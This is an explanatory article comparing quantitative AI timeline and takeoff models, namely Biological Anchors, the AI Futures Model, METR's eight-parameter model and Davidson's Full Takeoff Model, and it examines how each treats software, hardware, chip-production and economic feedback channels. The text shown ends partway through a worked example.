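# Hardware research, economic automation and other feedback channels in AI timeline models

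## What feedback channels could a timeline model contain?

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that gives dates or probabilities for AI reaching a stated milestone. Depending on the model, the milestone may be AI that could do nearly all the research and development (R&D) at AI companies, AI that could do nearly all cognitive work in the economy, or transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Most models treat AI progress as the result of a few inputs, chiefly computing power and the algorithms that use it, and project those inputs forward to the level the modeller thinks the milestone requires.

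More capable AI can raise those same inputs by finding better training algorithms, helping design chips, running the machines that build chip factories, and earning the money that pays for all of this. Each of these routes is a feedback channel. Many timeline models let AI speed up research on its own software but assume the other inputs follow a fixed path. Whether that omission matters depends on how strong the missing channels are, how long they take to act, and which milestone the model forecasts.

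### Timelines and takeoff

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a small timeline model from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the more elaborate AI Futures Model. At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, its median date for AI performing more than 99% of AI R&D is late 2032. That median is taken from many simulations, which produce a spread of dates.

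A takeoff forecast estimates how long the world will take to get from one milestone to a much higher one. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its model gave a median takeoff length of about three years and a median date of 2043 for the second milestone. Some models, including the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecast both dates and takeoff lengths.

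A feedback channel that has no effect until automation is widespread can greatly shorten a takeoff while barely changing its start date. A published number can be either a model's output or its maker's own belief. Davidson, for example, adjusted his model's results by eye, partly because the model ignores lags in training and deploying AI, and his 90th percentile for takeoff length rose from 12.5 years to 20.

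### Effective compute and its three growth rates

AI developers can improve a system by using more computation or by using better software, as Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain. More computation comes in turn from spending more money or from hardware that computes more for the same money. Software here covers everything apart from the hardware: architectures, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. Effective compute puts these sources of progress into one quantity. If an algorithm of 2025 gets as much out of one arithmetic operation as an algorithm of 2020 got out of ten, the operation counts as ten. For the largest training run, Davidson writes:

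effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of computation per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, computation per dollar every two and a half years, and spending every twenty months. Effective compute then doubles 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2 times a year, which is fourfold growth. If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, the total would rise to 2.4 doublings a year. If AI instead doubled the pace of software progress, the total would rise to 3.0, because the same proportional speed-up adds more to a term that is already growing faster.

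The four channels enter this sum as follows.

| Channel | What more capable AI does | Term it moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Speeds up research on algorithms | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Hardware research | Speeds up research that makes chips better or cheaper per computation | Computation per dollar |
| Chip production | With robots, speeds up the building of chips, factories, power plants and data centres | Dollars spent, by raising how much the industry can supply |
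| Economic | Raises revenue or total output, part of which pays for compute and research | Dollars spent |

Chip production fits least neatly into Davidson's sum. If every chip factory is already full, extra dollars bid up the price of chips and computation per dollar falls, so spending adds to effective compute only as fast as the industry can build. Davidson's guess that world spending on computation could double about every three years rests partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory and how fast munitions output grew in wartime. The "dollars" term therefore depends partly on the speed of construction. Robots that build faster would loosen that limit, and if they also build more cheaply, they would raise computation per dollar too.

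The economic channel can operate through a single AI company or the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one variable to represent either the company's revenue or GDP. A company whose sales are rising can buy more chips long before GDP rises noticeably. The paper calls this company-level loop self-evident, which seems fair as a claim that the loop exists but doesn't establish how large its effect is. For the whole economy, Davidson gives an example in which GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%. If the share of GDP going to training stays the same, spending on training grows four percentage points faster.

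The channels also affect one another. Software researchers need computation to run experiments, so more and better chips raise the first term as well as the other two. Revenue pays for both researchers and chips.

### The research equation

Two of the channels run through research, so a model needs a rule for how much progress a given research effort buys. The usual rule comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, including data on chess programs. Written for a technology with efficiency A and research effort E, it is

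$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress becomes when more people or AI systems work at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress made this year. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

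The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvement gets as the technology advances. At β = 0, constant effort yields the same percentage gain each year. At β = 1, it yields the same absolute gain each year, which is a shrinking percentage. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. A grows at a steady percentage rate only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, meaning that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. A therefore grows r times as fast as effort. Each time cumulative research input doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

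So far effort comes from outside. A loop closes when the technology supplies the effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and the stock of computing hardware, c, stays fixed. Effort is then c times A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

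$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Otherwise it stays level or falls.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a simple example to show that a feedback loop can either speed up or fade. An imaginary system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. That adds 2 units of input, so inputs grow by 1%. Later the system has 400 units of input. To keep growing at 1% it must add 4 units, which requires 40 units of output. If output has reached only 30, input growth slows to 0.75%. If output has reached 60, growth rises to 1.5%. The paper also gives world population as a historical example of acceleration. The doubling that began in the year 0 took about 1,100 years and the one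 that began in 1960 took 40, which the paper attributes to larger populations producing more ideas as well as more food.

The next table works out the fully automated case, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes one year.

| r | Second doubling (years) | Third | Fourth | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 25 |
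| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.3 |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years. This hyperbolic growth mainly shows that the equation must stop holding at some point, since real technologies run into physical limits.

Over a limited forecast period, whether r exceeds 1 matters less than its prominence in this literature suggests. Ten doublings take 25 years at r = 0.8 and about 6 years at r = 1.25, but four doublings, a sixteenfold gain, take 5.3 and 3.3 years. Even a fading loop produces much faster progress than no loop. With the β that corresponds to r = 0.8 and constant research effort, the same four doublings would take over 22 years, although growth in human effort narrows that gap in practice. Falling short of r = 1 is therefore not a reason to leave a channel out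 of a model.

Channels that fall short of the threshold on their own can also cross it together. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a loop is the product of the responses along it. Suppose 1% more capability brings 0.5% more revenue, investment in compute rises in step with revenue, and 1% more compute brings 0.6% more capability. The economic loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and would fade on its own. Adding a software loop of strength 0.8 brings the total to 1.1, which is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar condition for an economy with several research sectors. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic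 loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

These results depend on assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI points out that the fixed-hardware calculation treats thinking as the only input to research. If software progress also needs experiments, and the experiments need chips, the calculation overstates what software can do alone. A constant λ is also doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, though its author still expects automated R&D to produce a technological explosion. The assumption of a constant λ makes the later columns of the table, where the number of AI researchers is largest, the least trustworthy.

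The value of r also does not determine how long a loop takes in calendar time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the time a feedback process takes to complete one cycle, by analogy with population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The equation above has no such delay, because in it a better algorithm helps with research as soon as it exists. Many real loops take months or years to complete a cycle. A hardware loop could therefore have a higher r than a software loop and still contribute nothing before the date being forecast.

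### Past trends already contain feedback

A variable in a model is exogenous if the modeller fixes its path in advance, and endogenous if the model calculates it from other variables. Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast that estimated the computation needed for advanced AI partly from biology, treated computation per dollar as exogenous, extending its past trend of doubling every two and a half years. Davidson made it endogenous, calculating it from spending on hardware research, with AI doing a growing share of that research. Eth and Davidson held hardware constant to isolate the effect of software.

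People describe both models that hold hardware constant and models that continue its past trend as leaving out the hardware channel. But holding hardware constant omits all of its growth, whereas continuing the trend omits only any increase in feedback since the period used to set it. The trend already includes some feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long run better chip-design tools, and Cunningham and colleagues say that AI has had feedback loops for a long time.

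This risks counting the same help twice. Suppose AI tools made chip research 5% faster, on average, over the years used to estimate the trend, and now make it 20% faster than it would be without AI. Multiplying the trend by 1.20 counts the first 5% again. The right multiplier is 1.20/1.05, or about 1.14.

Something similar may have happened on the software side in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, one of the methods started from a present-day speed-up of 1.1, close to what the forecasters had found by comparing with essentially no AI assistance. They applied this speed-up to a trend from years when researchers already had some of that assistance. The overlap cannot be more than about 10%, so it makes little difference to those forecasts.

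Double counting could cause a large error in projected spending. Companies have been buying chips partly with revenue from AI products, or with money from investors who expected such revenue. A model that extends the past growth of spending and then adds a revenue loop counts some of that money twice. The modeller can avoid this by calculating spending from revenue and outside finance instead of the trend, or by keeping the trend and adding only the feedback that exceeds what the trend already includes.

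Replacing a trend can also make a forecast slower. Extending a capability trend also extends the compute trend behind it, but part of the growth in the largest training runs came from giving them a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot exceed 100%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines a related case using the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a given reliability. The paper assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derives that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, month-long tasks at 80% reliability then arrive seven years later than a plain extension of the trend suggests. That result depends on an assumption that rules out a self-sustaining software loop, so a reader who expects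 such a loop should expect a shorter delay.

Double counting can also enter through r itself. Erdil and colleagues warn that a measure of research input may miss things that contributed to the output, such as the growing amount of computation used for software experiments. If an estimate attributes gains from better chips to researchers, r for software comes out too high, and a model that then adds a hardware channel counts those chips again. The natural fix is to count researchers and experimental computation together, but the data may not allow it. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference.

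## Which models leave these channels out, and why?

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report did not let AI affect any of its own inputs. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, then worked out when someone could afford that much. The date depended on the three terms of Davidson's sum, and Cotra chose the path of each in advance. She assumed that computation per dollar would continue its past trend and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. These trends slowed in later decades, and the median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

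In this setup, an AI system that did half of all chip design in 2040 would not change the price of computation in 2045. The setup also leaves out the software channel. In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because she had not previously considered how AI systems short of the transformative level could attract more spending and speed up research.

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasts use only the date as an input. METR plots the time horizon of each leading AI system against its release date, and a forecaster can extend the line. At the time of AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the longest measured horizon was around 14 hours. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings, or a little under two and a half years at roughly the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project,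 has estimated that AI needs a horizon of around 125 years of work to replace human coders, which would take another seven doublings and about as long again. Others think a much shorter horizon would be enough.

A straight-line extrapolation isn't really a forecast without feedback, because it assumes continued growth in the chips and research staff behind the trend. On AXRP, Lifland says that neither can keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years. Extending the line straight into the 2030s therefore assumes that something will make up for the slower inputs, and the obvious candidate is AI's own help with software, chips or revenue.

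Extrapolating AI revenue relies on a similar hidden assumption. If leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue in late 2025 and that revenue grew 4.1-fold every year, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The calculation assumes an enormous economic effect but doesn't model how AI would produce it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures Model on December 31, 2025. The model follows the leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The second ends with AI that also matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the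 best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

To date the first milestone, the December version converts METR's trend from calendar time into effective compute and extends it to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. That gives a required level of effective compute. The rest of the model calculates when the company reaches it. Software efficiency, S, grows according to

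$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\, T X$$

which is the research equation with effort split into research taste, T, and experiment throughput, X. Throughput combines experiment compute, C, with coding labour, L, which counts people and AI together:

$$X = \left(a\,C^{0.65\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{0.5\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx -0.155$$

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give diminishing returns to each input. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so even unlimited coding labour cannot raise X above a ceiling set by C. Lifland recalls on AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold.

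A higher S means more effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its taste. This raises L and T, so S grows faster. This software channel is the only feedback loop in the model. The modellers set the paths of the company's compute stock and human workforce in advance, and fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.

The missing channels would act mainly by increasing C, the company's compute. With unlimited coding labour, research effort X is proportional to C to the power 0.65, so doubling the company's chips would raise research effort by 57% and also double the compute available for training. Better chip designs, automated factories and higher revenue could each double C, but in the model no level of AI capability causes such a doubling.

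On AXRP, Lifland explains the model's slowing compute path by saying he expects compute growth to slow in a few years if AI hasn't automated much by then. But the model also applies this path to simulations that don't meet his condition because AI has already taken over all of AI research.

The fixed path also makes the length of a takeoff depend on when it starts. With one setting for how quickly horizon doublings get easier, getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 2.7 years. With a setting close to plain exponential growth, the Automated Coder arrives around 2040 and the same progress takes more than four years. The modellers' best explanation is that compute is growing more slowly by 2040, and the AI Futures Project confirmed in a reply to a reader that growth in both compute and human labour slows in later years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has doubts about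 this pattern and suspects that a late takeoff would be very fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then. An economic channel would also weaken the pattern, since a company that could replace its coding staff would have little trouble raising money for chips in any year.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the software loop. At the median settings, improvements in taste alone can't sustain acceleration. Each doubling of the research speed-up takes about 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to r of about 0.8 in the earlier table. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the other 62%, progress depends more on growing compute, so an extra source of compute could make a large difference. The modellers say that their model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years because it omits automated hardware research, automated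 hardware production and broad economic automation.

### Lifland's correction by judgement

Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff results by hand. His figures for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence imply the following changes.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | After his adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
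| Longer, or never | 57% | 40% |

The chance of a takeoff within three years rose from 43% to 60%. Lifland gave two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model projects. First, the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the general economy. Second, a company with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments, which would be a change within the software channel.

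Lifland didn't say how many percentage points each reason accounted for, but he thought the missing automation justified a sizeable change in the slower part of the distribution. If software can't sustain an acceleration by itself, more and better chips might still lead to superintelligence within three years. The one-year figure moved by only four points. Hardware and economic automation take longer to have an effect than software research, though Lifland thought they might matter even within a year.

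The 17-point rise is a poor estimate of the missing channels' effect, because the shift to compute-light research also raised it. Lifland thought unknown mistakes in the model were probably a reason to expect a slower takeoff, which lowered it, although he judged the opposing considerations stronger.

He moved the forecast for the Automated Coder the other way, from late 2030 in the model to mid 2032. His main reasons included unknown limitations of the model and a possible shortage of training data, but not hardware or economic automation. He therefore treats leaving them out as a serious flaw in a takeoff forecast but a minor one in a forecast of the first milestone.

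### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

One method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. The estimate of current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who expected AI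 to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, which the forecasters think was probably an overestimate.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder to have. The model uses revenue as a measure of capability and doesn't include its effect on chip purchases, so the economic channel is still missing.

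The compute and staffing paths were also unchanged from December, although Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, had come to expect higher spending on AI infrastructure. Two other changes made the forecast progress slower. The model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI before benefiting from a new algorithm, which lengthens takeoff somewhat. The forecasters also removed a case of double counting. Earlier versions calibrated the link between effective compute and horizons as if humans alone had produced recent progress, then added AI's help on top, which made the predicted dates too early.

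Lifland still shortens the model's takeoff, and the AI Futures Project gives hardware research, hardware production and general economic automation as his primary reasons. Halstead corrects for the same omission with an explicit rule. For each simulation, he draws a maximum takeoff length from four equally likely options (no limit, ten years, five years or two years) and shortens any takeoff that exceeds it. This halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of simulations, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence.

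Halstead's takeoff ends when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than the superintelligence in Lifland's December figures, so the two adjustments can't be compared directly. The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. In early October 2026, the August update was still the latest on the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

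### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR built his eight-parameter model from the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours, after finding the original very complex. It has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E_{1/2}]\big)$$

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI performs, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, E₁/₂ is the effective compute at which AI performs half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When f is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as many people as it would without AI. f never reaches 100%, and no amount of work on one task can replace work on another. METR describes these as deliberately conservative assumptions.

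As in the AI Futures Model, AI affects S and f but not compute or human staffing. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its annual growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. METR notes that the model, unlike Epoch AI's GATE, ignores effects on the wider economy that would feed back into AI progress. The model also leaves out the hardware channels, because compute is an input.

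Compute growth accounts for much of the research speedup in this model. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Going from 50% to 99% automation puts 50 times as many people on each remaining task, which speeds up software research by a factor of 50 to the power 0.21, or about 2.3. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which speeds up research by a factor of about 1.9 annually. Fifteen months of compute growth along the fixed path speeds up research as much as going from 50% to 99% automation. METR likewise finds that compute growth contributes more to research output than growth in labour.

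METR gives ranges for quantities such as α and β but only a single path for compute, so the simulated dates don't reflect uncertainty about future chips or spending. METR's page gives the median date as late 2032, then as mid 2032 further down. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa presents the result as a timeline to automated AI research and doesn't use the model to forecast takeoff, because the model has no separate term for superhuman research taste.

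| Model | Algorithmic progress | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Fixed path | Fixed paths for price and spending |
| Extended time horizon trend | No separate term | No separate term |
| *AI 2027* takeoff model (2025) | Responds to AI | Constant |
| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | Responds to AI | Fixed path, growth slows |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Responds to AI | Fixed path, growth slows |

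### Simplicity against completeness

The best argument for leaving the extra channels out is their long lead times. New factories take years to build, and if an Automated Coder arrives around 2030, AI that could speed up construction will barely have existed by then. This argument is strong for forecasts of the Automated Coder or of 99% automation of AI research, weaker for a takeoff that lasts several years, and weakest for milestones defined by AI's effect on the whole economy.

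This reason for leaving out feedback also applies less to investment than to factories. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are likely to increase AI spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the returns before the next. If so, compute already depends on how well AI is doing, and a modeller who fixes its path implicitly assumes what investors will conclude. Including the economic channel wouldn't always bring the forecast date forward, because disappointing products would leave compute below the fixed path.

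A second argument for leaving channels out is that there is little data with which to estimate their strength. Kwa would like to test his model on the years before 2026 but thinks this is probably impossible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. There is even less data on robots building chip factories. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and each new channel would require more guesses. But omitting a channel means guessing that its strength is zero, and the data don't support that guess either. Lifland and Halstead both reject it, but replace it with guesses of their own.

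Complexity can also make errors harder to find. METR points out that one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Model, which determines whether horizon growth speeds up, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Modelling hardware would do little to improve a forecast with that much uncertainty.

The history of *AI 2027* offers evidence both for and against leaving channels out. Its time horizon model, at median settings with accelerating horizon growth, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The later AI Futures Model gave December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from correcting the software feedback loop, where the forecasters had overlooked diminishing returns and made a programming error. Those mistakes distorted the forecast more than many omissions would have. But about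 another year came from adding experiment compute, which the older model had left out. The remaining two years came from revised parameters and slower assumed growth in compute and staff.

Kwa is reassured that his short model and the long one reach similar conclusions, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Such agreement is useful evidence about the parts where the methods differ, but not about the compute path, because all of these calculations fix compute in advance and assume its growth slows on a similar schedule.

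The simpler models are defensible for dates around 2030, because their other uncertainties are far larger than anything the hardware channels could plausibly add by then. For takeoff, even the AI Futures Model's developers correct its output by hand. This keeps the equations short, but readers can't examine an important assumption. Halstead's random cap is crude, but anyone who disagrees with it can replace his four options and recalculate, which isn't possible with Lifland's step from 43% to 60%.

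## How does the Full Takeoff Model include them?

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 as an extension of Biological Anchors. It replaces Cotra's fixed paths with ones calculated from research, investment and the work AI itself does. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs.

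In the Full Takeoff Model, AI contributes directly to software and hardware research. Economic automation feeds back through world output, and chip production benefits from it only as one industry among many.

### From training compute to automated tasks

The model moves forward in short time steps. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform 20% of tasks after a training run of 10³² FLOP (arithmetic operations) at 2020 levels of algorithmic efficiency, and all of them after 10³⁶. He calls the distance between the two the effective FLOP gap, which here is four orders of magnitude.

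Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. The second condition rarely matters, because training runs large enough to produce such AI imply a huge stock of chips. On his best guesses, by the time someone trained an AI able to do all cognitive work, the world could run about ten trillion copies of it.

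Davidson sets slightly lower thresholds for software and hardware research than for the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in general, it might already be able to do 40% of those in AI research.

### How AI labour joins human labour

As the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains, the model has three production functions, one each for software research, hardware research, and goods and services. The long version of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, introduces them in a simplified form:

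$$I_S = L_S^{\,1-f}\, C_S^{\,f}$$

$$I_H = K_H^{\,0.3}\, L_H^{\,0.7(1-f)}\, C_H^{\,0.7f}$$

$$Y = K_Y^{\,0.5}\, L_Y^{\,0.5(1-f)}\, C_Y^{\,0.5f}$$

I_S and I_H are the amounts of software and hardware research done in a year, and Y is world output. In each sector, L is the number of human workers, C is the effective compute that runs AI, and K is the physical capital, such as laboratory equipment and machinery. The automation share f starts near 0, when people do almost all the cognitive work, and ends at 1, when AI does all of it. Capital keeps a fixed exponent because neither people nor AI can replace it.

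Effective compute grows much faster than the human workforce, so research and output grow faster as f rises. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 100 × f percentage points to the growth of software research, 70 × f to hardware research and 50 × f to world output. The model's growth rates are continuously compounded, so 100% a year means multiplying by about 2.7 each year. The next table shows when these contributions overtake the growth Davidson expects from human investment alone.

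| Sector | Capital's exponent | Growth from human investment | Automation share at which AI adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0 | 25% a year | About 25% |
| Hardware research | 0.3 | 17% a year | About 25% |
| World output, and through it spending on chips | 0.5 | 22% a year | About 45% |

On these assumptions the economic channel becomes important later than the two research channels. All three thresholds are probably too low, because in the simplified equations plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that a threshold of 35% might be more realistic for software.

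The full model limits this substitution with CES functions, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Leaving out capital, a standard function of this kind is

$$I = \left[f\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{\rho} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where C/f is the AI labour on each automated task and L/(1−f) the human labour on each remaining one. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. People move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as many workers. If AI merely matches them on its own tasks, total output doubles. With unlimited AI labour, output rises eightfold and then stops, because the human tasks have become the bottleneck.

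Automating a fraction f of tasks generally multiplies output by between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. Capital still limits output even when AI does every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. In software research, the computation needed for experiments is the equivalent limit.

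### From research to better algorithms and chips

Research work accumulates, and the accumulated total determines the quality of algorithms and chips. Leaving out the penalty for researchers working in parallel, which the full model includes, the equations are

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = I, \qquad \frac{A}{A_0} = \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{r}$$

Q is cumulative research, A is either algorithmic efficiency or computation per dollar, and the subscript 0 marks starting values. This equation is another form of the research equation in the first section, with the same r.

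For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* puts r at 5.2, the ratio of two growth rates. From 2006 to 2022, the computation that a dollar of graphics processors could buy grew 28% a year, while cumulative research spending on semiconductors grew 5.4%. The same calculation for chips in general gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so returns appear to have fallen. For software, data on image recognition suggest an r of about 2.5. The report halves this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on a familiar benchmark and would probably make slower progress on AI that no one has built before.

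The model also reduces r towards zero as computation per dollar approaches physical limits, and it caps spending on hardware research. Davidson's summary gives the cap as 1% of world output, but the long report gives it as 3%.

With r at 5.2, hardware research could sustain its own acceleration even though 30% of the work depends on capital. Its strength by the first section's measure is 0.7 × 5.2, or about 3.6, compared with 1.25 for software, but hardware research takes longer to have an effect.

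One reason is that cumulative research responds slowly to increased spending. If growth in annual research spending rises from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative research takes about eight years to reach even 10%. AI labour avoids much of this delay. If AI doubles the research done this year, cumulative research grows twice as fast this year.

Better designs also improve only chips not yet made, whereas a better algorithm immediately improves the use of every chip already installed. The model therefore tracks the stock of chips separately from annual production. Suppose chips last two years and factories make the same number each year. A design twice as good raises the world's total computing power by 50% after one year and by 100% after two. The model also has an optional lag between finishing a design and starting to manufacture it, since a new chip can require upgrading a factory or building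 a new one.

### How spending responds

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up when governments and companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth. He assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year by his rule of thumb that each 1% is worth about $500 billion. Annual growth in human labour for software research then rises from 20% to 25%, and annual growth in hardware research rises from 4% to 17%.

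After the wake-up, world spending on chips grows at about 22% a year, and the largest training run takes a growing share of the world's computing power. That share doubles or triples each year until it reaches about 10%. The rising share can make the largest run ten or more times larger within a few years, but it adds no further growth once it levels off.

The model also includes economic feedback by adding any extra growth in world output to the growth of chip spending. Davidson treats spending as a count of chips and ignores the higher prices that a surge in demand would cause, so in effect chip factories expand in step with the economy.

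In the Full Takeoff Model, AI companies' earnings have no direct effect on investment. The model also leaves out AI's help with research outside software and hardware, which would raise world output further. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its treatment of chip spending conservative, since people would probably direct AI labour towards chip factories in particular. The model omits robots too, and it assigns each task to either physical capital or cognitive labour, so AI never replaces the manual workers who build a factory.

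### One year around the loop

The following example uses Davidson's parameters but isn't one of his simulations. At the start of the year, the largest training run uses 10³² operations, enough for AI to automate 20% of tasks in the economy. The run's share of world computing power has already reached its cap.

Without help from AI, cumulative software research would grow by 25%, which would raise algorithmic efficiency by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%. Cumulative hardware research would grow by 6%, which would raise computation per dollar by 5.2 × 6%, also 31%. Spending would grow by 22%. These rates add up to 84%, so effective compute would rise 2.3-fold.

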